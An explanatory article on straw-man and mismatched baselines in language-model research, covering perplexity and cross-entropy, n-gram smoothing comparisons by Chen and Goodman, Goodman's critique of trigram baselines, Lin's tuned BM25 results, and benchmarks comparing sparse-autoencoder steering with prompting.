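# Straw-man baselines and non-comparable comparisons in language-model research

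## How language models are scored, and what a baseline is for

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, given the words before it. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "so long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and very little to "of" or "wasn't". Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words in a text gives the probability of the whole text. A chatbot writes its answers by repeatedly drawing the next word at random in proportion to these probabilities.

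Researchers who propose a new language model, or a new way of training one, usually argue for it by reporting that it scores better than another system, called the baseline. To judge that claim, a reader has to know what the score measures and what the baseline is meant to show.

### From counting words to training networks

Until neural networks displaced them, the usual language models were n-gram models, which predict a word from the n−1 words before it by counting. A bigram model uses one preceding word and a trigram model uses two. For a word z that follows the words x and y, the trigram estimate is a ratio of counts from the training text, where C(x y z) is the number of times the three words occur in that order:

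$$P(z \mid x\,y) \approx \frac{C(x\,y\,z)}{C(x\,y)}$$

This ratio causes problems because most acceptable word sequences never occur in any given training text. Goodman's 2001 technical report, *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, gives the example of a text that contains "party on" twenty times but never "party on Tuesday". The formula then gives "Tuesday" a probability of zero after "party on", and a speech recogniser built on it could never transcribe the phrase, however clearly someone spoke it. Smoothing fixes this by moving some probability from sequences seen in training to sequences that were not.

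Smoothing can change a probability by a factor of several hundred, even when the training text and the structure of the model stay the same. In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, Chen and Goodman (1998) build a bigram model from three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". Without smoothing, the model gives "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06, or one sentence in seventeen, and gives "Cher read a book" zero. They then apply the crudest smoothing method, which adds one to every count, and the probabilities become roughly 0.0001 and 0.00003, both far more sensible.

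A neural language model replaces the table of counts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, name two weaknesses of n-gram models that neural models avoid. The number of parameters in an n-gram model grows exponentially with n, and the model learns nothing about a sequence from similar sequences unless the words are identical. A neural model represents words that occur in similar contexts by similar numbers, so "party on Monday" in the training text can make "party on Tuesday" more likely. Large language models are neural models with under a billion to trillions of parameters. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

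Both kinds of model have hyperparameters, settings that researchers choose rather than let the model learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers normally choose hyperparameters by trying several values and scoring each on a development set, a body of text separate from the training text. They keep a third body of text, the test set, for the final score, because a researcher who keeps checking the test set while adjusting the model will gradually fit the model to it, even without training on it.

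Large language models are first trained to predict ordinary text (pretraining) and then usually trained further. A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, describe an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own outputs and adjusts its parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. When researchers measure the effect of either method, the natural baseline is the model before the extra training.

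### Perplexity and cross-entropy

The most direct way to score a language model is to take a test text and ask how probable the model makes it. A better model gives the real text a higher probability. The raw figure is awkward, though, because the probability of any text shrinks as the text gets longer. Researchers therefore average over its N words, written w₁, w₂ and so on. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits per word:

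$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is 2 raised to that power, which works out as the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

$$PP = 2^{H} = \sqrt[N]{\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})}}$$

Lower is better for both cross-entropy and perplexity. Cross-entropy is the number of bits per word that an ideal coding scheme would need to store the text using the model's predictions. Training software often reports it with natural logarithms, and dividing that figure by 0.693 converts it to bits. Perplexity is more like a count of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words at every step has a perplexity of 100, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of 6.64 bits per word.

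Jurafsky and Martin give a small example. A language has three words, red, blue and green, and the test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.04096. Its perplexity is the fifth root of the inverse of that number, about 1.89. The language still allows three words at every step, but the effective number of choices is below two because the model gives red a high probability.

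Chen and Goodman report that n-gram models typically have perplexities of about 50 to almost 1000 on English text, or 6 to 10 bits per word, depending on the type of text. Two perplexities are comparable only when the test text and the vocabulary are the same. Researchers can partly avoid this restriction by measuring bits per byte instead.

### The same gain as a percentage and in bits

If a new model lowers perplexity from 100 to 90, cross-entropy falls from 6.64 to 6.49 bits. The same improvement can therefore be reported correctly as a 10% reduction in perplexity or a reduction of only about 2% in cross-entropy.

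The gap arises because entropy is the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, so a fall of d bits cuts perplexity by the fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵈ, whatever the starting point. The first two columns below come from Goodman's conversion table, and the other two apply those conversions to a baseline with a perplexity of 100.

| Fall in bits per word | Fall in perplexity | Perplexity goes from 100 to | Fall as a share of the original 6.64 bits |
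|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 93 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 87 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 71 | 7.5% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 59 | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 15% |

Goodman notes that the literature reports reductions in perplexity more often than reductions in bits, and suggests in a footnote that this is probably because a 20% cut in perplexity sounds much better than 0.32 bits. Reductions in bits have the practical advantage that they can be added. Two successive 10% cuts take perplexity from 100 to 90 to 81, a total of 19%, whereas in bits each cut is 0.15 and the total is 0.30. The percentage fall in bits is probably the least useful of the three figures, since it depends on the baseline's perplexity. A 10% cut in perplexity reduces bits by 2.3% if the baseline's perplexity is 100, but by 1.5% if it is 1000.

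The choice of baseline affects the size of a reported improvement much more than the choice of unit does. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored them on the same test text. The unigram model, which uses only how common each word is, had a perplexity of 962. The bigram model had 170 and the trigram model 109. The trigram model's score of 109 is therefore a 36% improvement (0.64 bits) over the bigram model, but an 89% improvement (3.14 bits) over the unigram model.

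Lower perplexity also does not always make a system much more useful. Goodman combined many techniques and compared the result with a plain trigram model that used Katz smoothing, a standard method of the time. On a large data set without punctuation, perplexity fell by 38%, while the error rate of a speech recogniser using the model fell by 8.9%. Cache models, which raise the probability of recently used words, also give relatively large gains in perplexity but relatively small ones in word errors. This is one reason researchers often score large language models on tasks instead, for example by the share of test questions they answer correctly, though these scores also need a baseline.

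### What "better than the baseline" asserts

Authors who write that their method beats the baseline are usually making two claims. The first is that the new idea caused the gain, rather than some other difference between the two systems. The second is that the gain goes beyond what people could already get from existing methods. These claims need different baselines, but they are easy to confuse, and authors often rely on a single row in a results table to support both.

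For the claim about cause, the right baseline is a copy of the new system without the new idea. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, put this in the notation that statisticians use for medical trials. Let ψ be the training recipe, meaning everything the researchers control: the architecture, the data, the random seeds and so on. Let a be the change under study and y the score. The effect of the change is

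$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[\,y(a) \mid \psi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y(\varnothing) \mid \psi\,]$$

where y(∅) is the score of the unmodified recipe and 𝔼 stands for the average over chance variation. The same ψ appears in both terms, and that is the whole point. If the baseline also had less data or an older architecture, the subtraction still gives a number, but the number mixes the effect of a with the effects of everything else.

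König and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. Newer families of models need much less computation than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but so could the training data, which changed over the same years. There is evidence that developers increasingly chose data to resemble the benchmark tasks. Comparing old models with new ones cannot separate the two explanations.

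When a method has several new parts, researchers can remove them one at a time and score what is left, a procedure called ablation. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) complains that too many authors introduce several changes at once without doing this, so nobody can tell which change mattered. It concedes that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require more computation than researchers have. This is a serious obstacle for the largest models, which developers can often train only once. Researchers then run the ablation on small models and assume that the result carries over to large ones.

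To support a claim of progress, the baseline has to be the best known alternative, not just a copy of the model without the new idea. In the tutorial *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) tells engineering students to compare against "the strongest reasonable alternative, not the easiest one". Language modelling has long had public baselines of this kind. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues used a trigram model to reach 1.75 bits per character on a published collection of English text. They proposed the collection as a standard for measuring progress and offered their figure as the first result for others to improve on.

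A new idea can improve a model without making it better than the best published one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model with the idea has a perplexity of 95, an otherwise identical model without it has 105, and the best published model has 90 (lower is better). The idea works, but the published model is still better. Now suppose the new model and its copy without the idea both have 85. The new model beats the published one, but for some reason other than the idea, perhaps more training data. If a paper left out the copy and compared the new model only with the published one, readers couldn't tell this, and the result would look like a clear success.

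An idea that improves a weak model from 105 to 95 sometimes gives a similar gain on a strong model that already scores 90, but not always, because the effect in the formula above is specific to a particular recipe ψ. Goodman found significant interactions when combining techniques that others had mostly studied separately. Moving to longer n-grams, for instance, helps more with one smoothing method than with another. The most informative experiment is therefore to add the new idea to the best known system and change nothing else. That system is then both the matched copy and the strongest alternative, so one comparison can support both claims.

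"Best known" should include cheap and unfashionable methods, which authors of complicated ones can overlook. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, treat the comparison with a simple model as a requirement of its own, beside ablations and comparisons with the state of the art. They took 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers that had introduced new deep-learning methods and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write a baseline for each. Their measure places the baseline's score M on a scale between a trivial predictor (one that always guesses the average, say) and the published method:

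$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{published}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

A baseline has a strength of 0 if it is no better than the trivial guess and 1 if it equals the published method. The median strength over the 36 tasks was 0.955, and on 12 of them the automatic baseline matched or beat the published score. The baselines were "simple" only in a loose sense, since the rules allowed small neural networks and mainly excluded pretrained models, graphics processors and long running times. The tasks also come from the physical and life sciences, not language modelling. Still, a method can be far better than a trivial guess but hardly better than a baseline that takes half an hour to compute on an ordinary processor, and readers cannot see this in a results table that lists only the trivial guess.

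## What makes a baseline a straw man

A straw-man baseline is clearly weaker than one the authors could readily have used. A system was readily available if someone had already published it and the authors could have run it on their own data and computers. How much weaker counts as "clearly" depends on the size of the claimed gain. A baseline that falls one point short of the best alternative does little harm if the new method wins by twenty points, but it undoes the whole result if the method wins by one. For scores where higher is better, the share of the gain that comes from the weakness of the baseline is

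$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{available}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where S with the subscript "available" is the score of the best system the authors could readily have used. A share of 0 means that they used it. A share of 1 or more means that the new method is no better than the system they left out.

A straw-man baseline always makes the new method look better than it is. A simple or old baseline isn't necessarily a straw man, since it may still be the best one available. A mismatched baseline, which differs from the new system in something besides the idea under test, isn't necessarily one either, because the difference can favour either side. If the baseline had more training data and still lost, for example, the new method deserves more credit.

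In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) distinguish baseline hacking, where authors choose weak systems to compare with, from baseline nerfing, where they choose a strong system but tune it less than their own. Their example of hacking is the launch of Claude 3, which Anthropic compared with GPT-4 although the more powerful GPT-4 Turbo was available. They think nerfing can plausibly happen by accident but hacking can't. That seems too strict, because authors also inherit weak baselines. In *Backing off towards simplicity*, an essay based on a 2017 talk, Smerity points out that many baselines begin as teaching code, written to be easy to follow rather than to score well. Authors then copy the scores from one paper to the next without updating them.

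### Goodman's complaint about the trigram

Goodman's 2001 technical report ends with what he calls a "long rambling cynical diatribe" about his field, and the part headed "Progress is Illusory" describes the straw-man baseline in language modelling. Authors typically start by pointing out that a trigram can use only the previous two words. They then propose a model with a longer memory, compare it with a trigram and report a lower perplexity.

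This comparison shows that a longer memory helps, which few people doubted, but not that the proposed memory is better than existing ones. The obvious way to lengthen a trigram's memory is to use a 5-gram instead. Another way is to add a cache, a technique that was more than ten years old by then. According to Goodman, authors almost never compared their models with a well-smoothed 5-gram, let alone a trigram with a cache.

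The strength of a 5-gram baseline depends on its smoothing. In Goodman's experiments, 5-grams gave a large gain with Kneser-Ney smoothing, the best method he tested. Without it, they did worse than trigrams on small and medium amounts of training text. An author who tried a 5-gram with an older smoothing method could therefore have wrongly concluded that longer n-grams were useless as a baseline.

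Goodman's tests of a structured language model show why the missing baselines matter. Such a model works out a sentence's grammar as it goes, so it can connect a verb with a distant subject. Chelba and Jelinek, who developed the model, had reported an 11% reduction in perplexity over a trigram. When Goodman used the same simple smoothing for all the models he compared, the structured model on its own had a perplexity of 167.5, against 160.0 for a 5-gram and 143.4 for a trigram with a 160-word cache.

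The grammar was still useful. Mixing the structured model's predictions with the 5-gram's lowered perplexity by a further 9.9%, and mixing them with the cached trigram's lowered it by 8.8%. A comparison with a plain trigram can show neither that the structured model was worse than these two simpler models nor that it contained information they both lacked.

### Adding something to one side only

Some authors did use a cache, but Goodman complains that they usually added it only to their own model and not to the trigram. The abstract, introduction and conclusion would then compare the new model plus a cache to a trigram without one. Suppose a trigram has a perplexity of 100, the same trigram with a cache has 85, and the new model with a cache has 80. The abstract can correctly report a 20% reduction, but the new idea accounts only for the drop from 85 to 80, which is about 6%.

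The cache can be hard to recognise. In a trigger model, seeing one word raises the probability of others, so "school" makes "teacher" more likely. Seeing "school" also makes "school" itself more likely, and Goodman says these self-triggers are the most useful. They have the same effect as a cache, so he concludes that a trigger model is "just a cache after all".

Published results suggest that this is largely but not entirely true. In Rosenfeld's 1994 thesis, triggers reduced perplexity by about 25%, but only by around 7% to 15% when the model already had a cache. These reductions equal 0.42 bits per word without the cache and 0.10 to 0.23 with it. A cache therefore replaces roughly two fifths to three quarters of the gain from triggers, and the rest seems to come from related words such as "teacher".

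One-sided additions also occur in comparisons of large language models. Leech and colleagues describe one from the launch of Google's Gemini, on school-level mathematics problems from a test called GSM8K. Google let Gemini answer each problem 32 times and scored the most common answer. Google's reported score for GPT-4 Turbo came from a prompt with five worked examples and no voting. Majority voting works with any model, so the comparison mixed the difference between the models with the benefit of voting. To separate the two, a reader would need a score for GPT-4 Turbo with the same 32-answer vote, or for Gemini without it.

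### Standard baselines, unusual ones and "fair" ones

The trigram is a hard case for the definition because it was the standard model. Most commercial speech recognisers used one, as did at least the first pass of most research systems, because trigrams were compact and fast to search. Goodman acknowledges this, and says it let researchers plausibly call the trigram "state-of-the-art".

Whether the trigram was a straw man depends on what the authors claimed. For an engineer deciding whether to replace the trigram in a product, it is the right baseline, as long as the comparison includes memory and speed as well as accuracy. But if the authors claimed to have found a better way of using distant words, the relevant alternatives are the 5-gram and the cache, and the trigram is a straw man even if many products use it.

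The opposite case is a baseline that few people would choose. Martin and colleagues (1999) combined Kneser-Ney smoothing with word classes, phrases and skipping models, which predict from words further back while ignoring some in between. They mainly compared the result with a trigram that used interpolated linear discounting, a smoothing method that Goodman calls "a poor baseline". This baseline easily fits the definition, because their own system used Kneser-Ney smoothing, so they had a better baseline available.

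However, they also reported their gain over Kneser-Ney smoothing alone, which lets readers compare their result with Goodman's combined system. The gain over linear discounting would not have allowed this. Their reduction in perplexity was about 14%, against 34% for Goodman's system over the same baseline, or 0.22 and 0.60 bits per word. Goodman attributes the difference mainly to caching, 5-grams and sentence-mixture models, which use separate models for different types of sentence. A weak baseline does much less damage when the same paper also gives results for a strong one.

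Goodman's own baseline raises the same problem. He advertises his result as perhaps the largest reduction in perplexity over a "fair baseline", a trigram with Katz smoothing, but he and Chen had already shown that Kneser-Ney smoothing was better. In a footnote to the diatribe, he asks whether his own work doesn't "do all those same bad things". He answers no, because he never claims that trigrams are the state of the art, but he admits that calling them fair is misleading. A further note calls this defence "weasling" and hypocritical.

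The joke has some basis, because Goodman's combined model includes a cache and his baseline doesn't, a comparison he criticises in other people's abstracts. His largest reduction, 50%, comes from a training set of only 100,000 words, where caching helps most, and he admits that this gain has no real-world value. But his claim is about what all the known techniques achieve together, and the cache is one of them. He also tests each technique alone and then removes each one from the combination, so readers can work out how much of the total comes from caching. The same baseline would be a straw man if he were presenting a single new idea without that breakdown.

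### Leaving out the simplest alternative

The simplest way to make a chatbot talk about something is to ask it to. Researchers have also developed ways to control language models through their internal activity, and these methods should be compared with asking. Many of them use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained on the language model's internal activity. It breaks that activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If so, they could read the feature to detect the concept in a text, or turn it up to steer the model towards the concept.

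In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with a range of alternatives, because earlier benchmarks had covered only a few methods on small problems. They used two layers from each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published list of features for that layer's autoencoder. If anything, this should have helped the autoencoders, since each concept was the label of one of their features.

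In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts containing a concept from texts without it. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. If a method had an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the strength using five instructions per concept and scored the method on five others.

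| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a weighted sum trained to detect the concept) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
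| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The most damaging result for the autoencoders is probably that the word counter, which doesn't look inside the language model, detects concepts far better than they do. For steering, a prompt scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder. The subtitle's claim that "even simple baselines" outperform sparse autoencoders doesn't hold for every baseline on both tests, since the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the autoencoder.

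The comparison was also mismatched because most of the rival methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, while the autoencoder learned its features without labels and relied on automatically written descriptions of them. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the detection gap came from picking the wrong feature. Steering didn't improve, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor feature labels explain at least part of the autoencoder's weak results.

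Later work also supports that explanation for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by their measured effect on the model's confidence markedly raised steering scores on three models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. With these labels, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA, but still not as well as prompts.

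The claim about LoRA needs some caution because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used a different list of concepts. Their own tags, such as "baseball", may be easier. Prompting also scored higher on them, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the simpler labels. Their comparison with prompting is better matched because both methods used the same tags. When rated only on the presence of the concept, the autoencoders scored nearly as well as prompting. This suggests that better labels helped and that the remaining gap is mostly in fluency and instruction following.

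Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a feature represents a concept, since a prompt's success tells us little about that. But it doesn't apply if the aim is to control a model in practice, because users already have the instruction-trained model. A paper that recommends a steering method to them without testing a prompt has left out the strongest alternative.

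### Old methods, carefully tuned

A good method can also be a straw-man baseline if the authors get worse results from it than it can produce. Jimmy Lin's opinion piece *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018) makes this complaint about research on search engines. Lin examined two recent papers, which he did not name, that proposed neural networks for ranking documents. Both reported results on Robust04, a collection of news articles with queries and human judgements of which articles are relevant. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant articles appear nearer the top of the ranking.

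Lin ran a much older method on the same data. It ranks articles with BM25, a formula based on the query words they contain, then uses RM3 to add words from the top results to the query and searches again. He tuned both parts together and used each paper's split of queries into tuning and test sets.

| | Best baseline in the paper | New neural method | Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 | Share of the gain due to the weak baseline |
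|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.2865 | 0.2971 | 0.2973 | 1.0 |
| Paper 2 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.2956 | 2.1 |

Paper 1 is a borderline case. It tuned its basic keyword search well and included RM3, but used a ranking formula slightly weaker than BM25. This lowered the baseline's score by 0.011, as much as the paper's claimed gain. The neural method still had a small lead on another measure, the proportion of relevant articles among the first twenty.

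Paper 2 is a clearer case because it called its baselines "very strong", although they included no query expansion and even its plain BM25 scored lower than Lin's. Lin adds that the authors mainly wanted to improve on earlier neural models, which they did, and that Robust04 was a side experiment. The baselines were straw men for the claim that the method beat traditional search, but not for the claim that it beat earlier neural models.

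Two papers are too few to show how common the problem is, and Lin says he isn't generalising to the whole literature. He doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct. Tuning a baseline carefully only shrinks researchers' own gains, so he suspects that confirmation bias leads them to stop tuning early.

Lin argues that the choice of baseline matters even though a neural network can rerank the results of any search method, because techniques that improve a weak baseline often fail to improve a strong one. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that Lin co-wrote, tested this by adding five neural models to his tuned baseline. Only one, DRMM, gave a statistically significant improvement, from 0.3033 to 0.3152. Its inventors had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279 over plain BM25. The idea behind DRMM was therefore sound, but its gain over the strong baseline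 was about half the one first published. Yang and colleagues concede that the particular software they used may have hurt the other four models' results.

Lin took back his scepticism, which he called his "heretical beliefs", in *The neural hype, justified!*, published in the December 2019 issue of the newsletter that had carried the original piece. He cited the progress of the intervening year, which came largely from BERT, a pretrained neural model that researchers had begun to use for ranking. His recantation concerns neural ranking in general and doesn't show that the earlier results were sound. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that a later study tested a larger set of the older neural methods with completely different code, and most of them still couldn't beat well-tuned keyword search.

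## Comparisons across different smoothing methods

Every n-gram baseline needs a smoothing method, and the choice can change perplexity more than many new ideas do. When authors describe their baseline only as "a trigram", readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the new idea and how much from poor smoothing in the baseline. The main methods differ in how they handle word sequences that are rare or absent in the training text.

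### Simple interpolation, Katz and Kneser-Ney

Simple interpolation averages the estimates from long and short contexts. For a word z after the words x and y, the smoothed probability is

$$P_{\text{interp}}(z \mid x\,y) = \lambda P_3(z \mid x\,y) + (1-\lambda)\big[\mu P_2(z \mid y) + (1-\mu) P_1(z)\big]$$

where P₃, P₂ and P₁ are the unsmoothed trigram, bigram and unigram estimates. The weights λ and μ lie between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the values that give the lowest perplexity on a development set. Suppose that "Tuesday" never follows "party on" in the training text, but makes up 1% of the words after "on" and 0.05% of all words. With λ = 0.6 and μ = 0.7, its probability after "party on" is 0.4 × (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.0005), or about 0.003. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, which some authors call deleted interpolation, refines this by using different weights for common and rare contexts.

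Katz smoothing starts from the observation that a sequence seen only once is probably rarer than its count suggests, since it may have turned up by chance. It corrects the counts with the Good-Turing formula, which replaces a count of r with

$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

where n with the subscript r is the number of different sequences that occur exactly r times. If 100,000 word pairs occur once and 25,000 occur twice, a pair seen once counts as 2 × 25,000 / 100,000, or half an occurrence. The same theory gives the total probability to set aside for unseen pairs, which is the number of pairs seen once divided by the length of the text. In a text of a million words, that would be 10%.

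For word pairs, Katz smoothing then uses one of two formulas:

$$P_{\text{Katz}}(z \mid y) = \begin{cases} d_r\,\dfrac{C(y\,z)}{C(y)} & \text{if } r = C(y\,z) > 0 \\[2ex] \alpha(y)\,P_1(z) & \text{if } C(y\,z) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The factor d is roughly r*/r, and α(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Slava Katz, who published the method in 1987, suggested leaving counts above five unchanged. If the training text contains the pair, the estimate uses the pair's reduced count and does not depend on how common z is in general. Otherwise the model "backs off" to the unigram estimate. A Katz trigram model backs off to the bigram estimate in the same way.

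Backing off gives poor estimates for words like "Francisco", an example used by Chen and Goodman and also by Goodman alone. "Francisco" is common in American news, but almost only after "San". Suppose a million-word text contains "Francisco" 500 times, always after "San", and "Tuesday" 500 times, after 150 different words. If neither word follows "on", Katz smoothing gives "on Francisco" and "on Tuesday" the same probability, because the words are equally common.

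Kneser-Ney smoothing avoids this by counting the different words that come before z instead of the occurrences of z. In the interpolated version, which Chen and Goodman recommend, the formula for word pairs is

$$P_{\text{KN}}(z \mid y) = \frac{\max\{C(y\,z) - D,\ 0\}}{C(y)} + \frac{D\,N(y\,\cdot)}{C(y)} \times \frac{N(\cdot\,z)}{N(\cdot\,\cdot)}$$

where N(y ·) is the number of different words that follow y, N(· z) is the number of different words that precede z, and N(· ·) is the number of different word pairs in the text. The first term subtracts a fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from the count of every pair that occurs. The second term shares out the probability that this frees. If the text has 400,000 different pairs, the last fraction is 1/400,000 for "Francisco" and 150/400,000 for "Tuesday". "On Tuesday" is now 150 times as likely as "on Francisco".

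The second term also applies to pairs that do occur. If "on Francisco" appeared once, perhaps because of a misprint, and "on Tuesday" also appeared once, Katz smoothing would still give them equal probabilities, while interpolated Kneser-Ney would favour "on Tuesday".

### Chen and Goodman's comparison

Before Chen and Goodman's work, published in several versions between 1996 and 1999, researchers had little evidence for choosing between these methods. Most earlier studies compared about two methods on one or two collections of text, with a single amount of training data. Katz's 1987 paper used one training corpus and a test set of 100 sentences. The trigram perplexities, which Chen and Goodman reprint, were 88 for Katz's method, 89 for Jelinek-Mercer and 91 for a method by Nádas. Katz concluded that the new method was at least as good as the other two.

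Chen and Goodman wrote their own code for all the widely used methods: adding a constant to every count, Jelinek-Mercer, Katz, Witten-Bell, absolute discounting and Kneser-Ney. Absolute discounting subtracts a fixed D, as Kneser-Ney does, but uses ordinary shorter-context estimates. They trained bigram and trigram models on 1 million words of mixed English writing, 3 million words of telephone conversations, 130 million words of broadcast news and 243 million words of newspaper and news-agency text. The training sets ranged from 100 sentences to 10 million on the largest collection. For each training set, a search program tuned the parameters on a development set.

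Kneser-Ney smoothing performed best for both bigrams and trigrams, on all four collections and at every training size. A modified version did even better. It subtracts different amounts from counts of one, two, and three or more, because Chen and Goodman found that the ideal discount rises quickly over the first few counts and then levels off.

The ranking of the methods below Kneser-Ney depended on the amount of training data. Jelinek-Mercer was better than Katz with little training text and worse with a lot. For trigrams on the two news collections, the ranking switched somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 training sentences. Two studies that both measured correctly, one training on 10,000 sentences and the other on a million, could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which method was better. More test sentences would not have resolved the disagreement, because it comes from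 the difference in training size.

To explain why Katz smoothing overtakes Jelinek-Mercer as the training text grows, Chen and Goodman score each method separately by how often a sequence occurred in that text. Katz is best for sequences with high counts, which become more common with more text, while Jelinek-Mercer is better than Katz for low counts. Kneser-Ney is best for low and zero counts, which still matter in large collections. With 10 million training sentences, trigrams that had never occurred in training still accounted for about 40% of the cross-entropy of their simple baseline.

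The earlier studies had other weaknesses. Katz compared the new method with an unspecified version of Jelinek-Mercer, and the difference between perplexities of 88 and 89 is only 0.016 bits per word. Chen and Goodman found that a badly chosen parameter can worsen results by several hundredths of a bit to more than a bit, and that the best value changes with the size of the training set. The original papers also left out details that affect the results. Even in Chen and Goodman's own experiments, a long passage that appeared twice in one telephone training set badly hurt a group of methods, so anyone testing only on that set would have ranked them wrongly.

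Scores from different samples are also hard to compare. When Chen and Goodman repeated their experiment on ten samples of broadcast news, the cross-entropy of a single method varied about as much as the methods differed from each other. The differences between methods on the same sample varied much less. A researcher who measured Kneser-Ney on one sample and took the Katz score from someone else's paper could easily have concluded that the worse method was better.

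The best smoothing method can beat a mediocre one by 0.2 bits per word or more, and a difference of 0.2 bits is a 13% reduction in perplexity. In Chen and Goodman's speech-recognition experiments, a difference of that size corresponded to about one fewer error per hundred words. Researchers who use Kneser-Ney smoothing in their own model and a mediocre method in the baseline can therefore report a 13% gain even if their new idea does nothing.

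### How smoothing changes the answers to other questions

Researchers have also reached wrong conclusions about other parts of a model because of the smoothing they used, for example about whether the model should look at more than two previous words. Goodman tested n-grams of every length from 1 to 10, and also 20-grams, with both Katz and interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing. Katz did best at around the trigram and got worse with longer n-grams, while Kneser-Ney kept improving or at least stayed level. With 284 million words of training text, moving from 4-grams to 5-grams lowered cross-entropy by 0.06 bits per word, 6-grams lowered it by another 0.02 and 7-grams by another 0.01.

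Low counts are again the reason. Longer sequences are more likely to occur only once in the training text, and Katz smoothing handles single occurrences poorly because it ignores the shorter contexts. Goodman thinks this partly explains why some earlier experiments found little benefit in longer contexts.

To save memory, researchers often use a count cutoff, dropping all sequences that occur no more than a certain number of times. Chen and Goodman found that with simple interpolation, dropping the trigrams that occurred once improved the model at most training sizes, because simple interpolation handles these trigrams so badly. With modified Kneser-Ney, cutoffs generally made the model worse. An experiment with only simple interpolation would wrongly suggest that rare trigrams contain no useful information.

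Even Kneser-Ney smoothing can mislead in this way. Goodman expected one of his skipping models, which already used several 5-gram contexts, to become more accurate when he added the complete context. Instead it got slightly worse, by 0.005 bits per word when trained on 10 million words. The cause was the single discount in his version of Kneser-Ney smoothing, and the problem went away when he used several.

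Some new models also provide some of the same benefit as smoothing, so they improve a well-smoothed baseline less. Goodman saw signs of this in the grammar-based structured language model. Mixing it with a Kneser-Ney trigram lowered perplexity by 6.7%, while mixing it with a trigram with a cache lowered perplexity by 8.8%, although the two trigrams started with almost the same perplexity. Goodman estimates that the benefits of the structured model and Kneser-Ney smoothing overlap by about 23%. This evidence is weak, however, because he calls the result odd and says his whole method of measuring overlap may be flawed.

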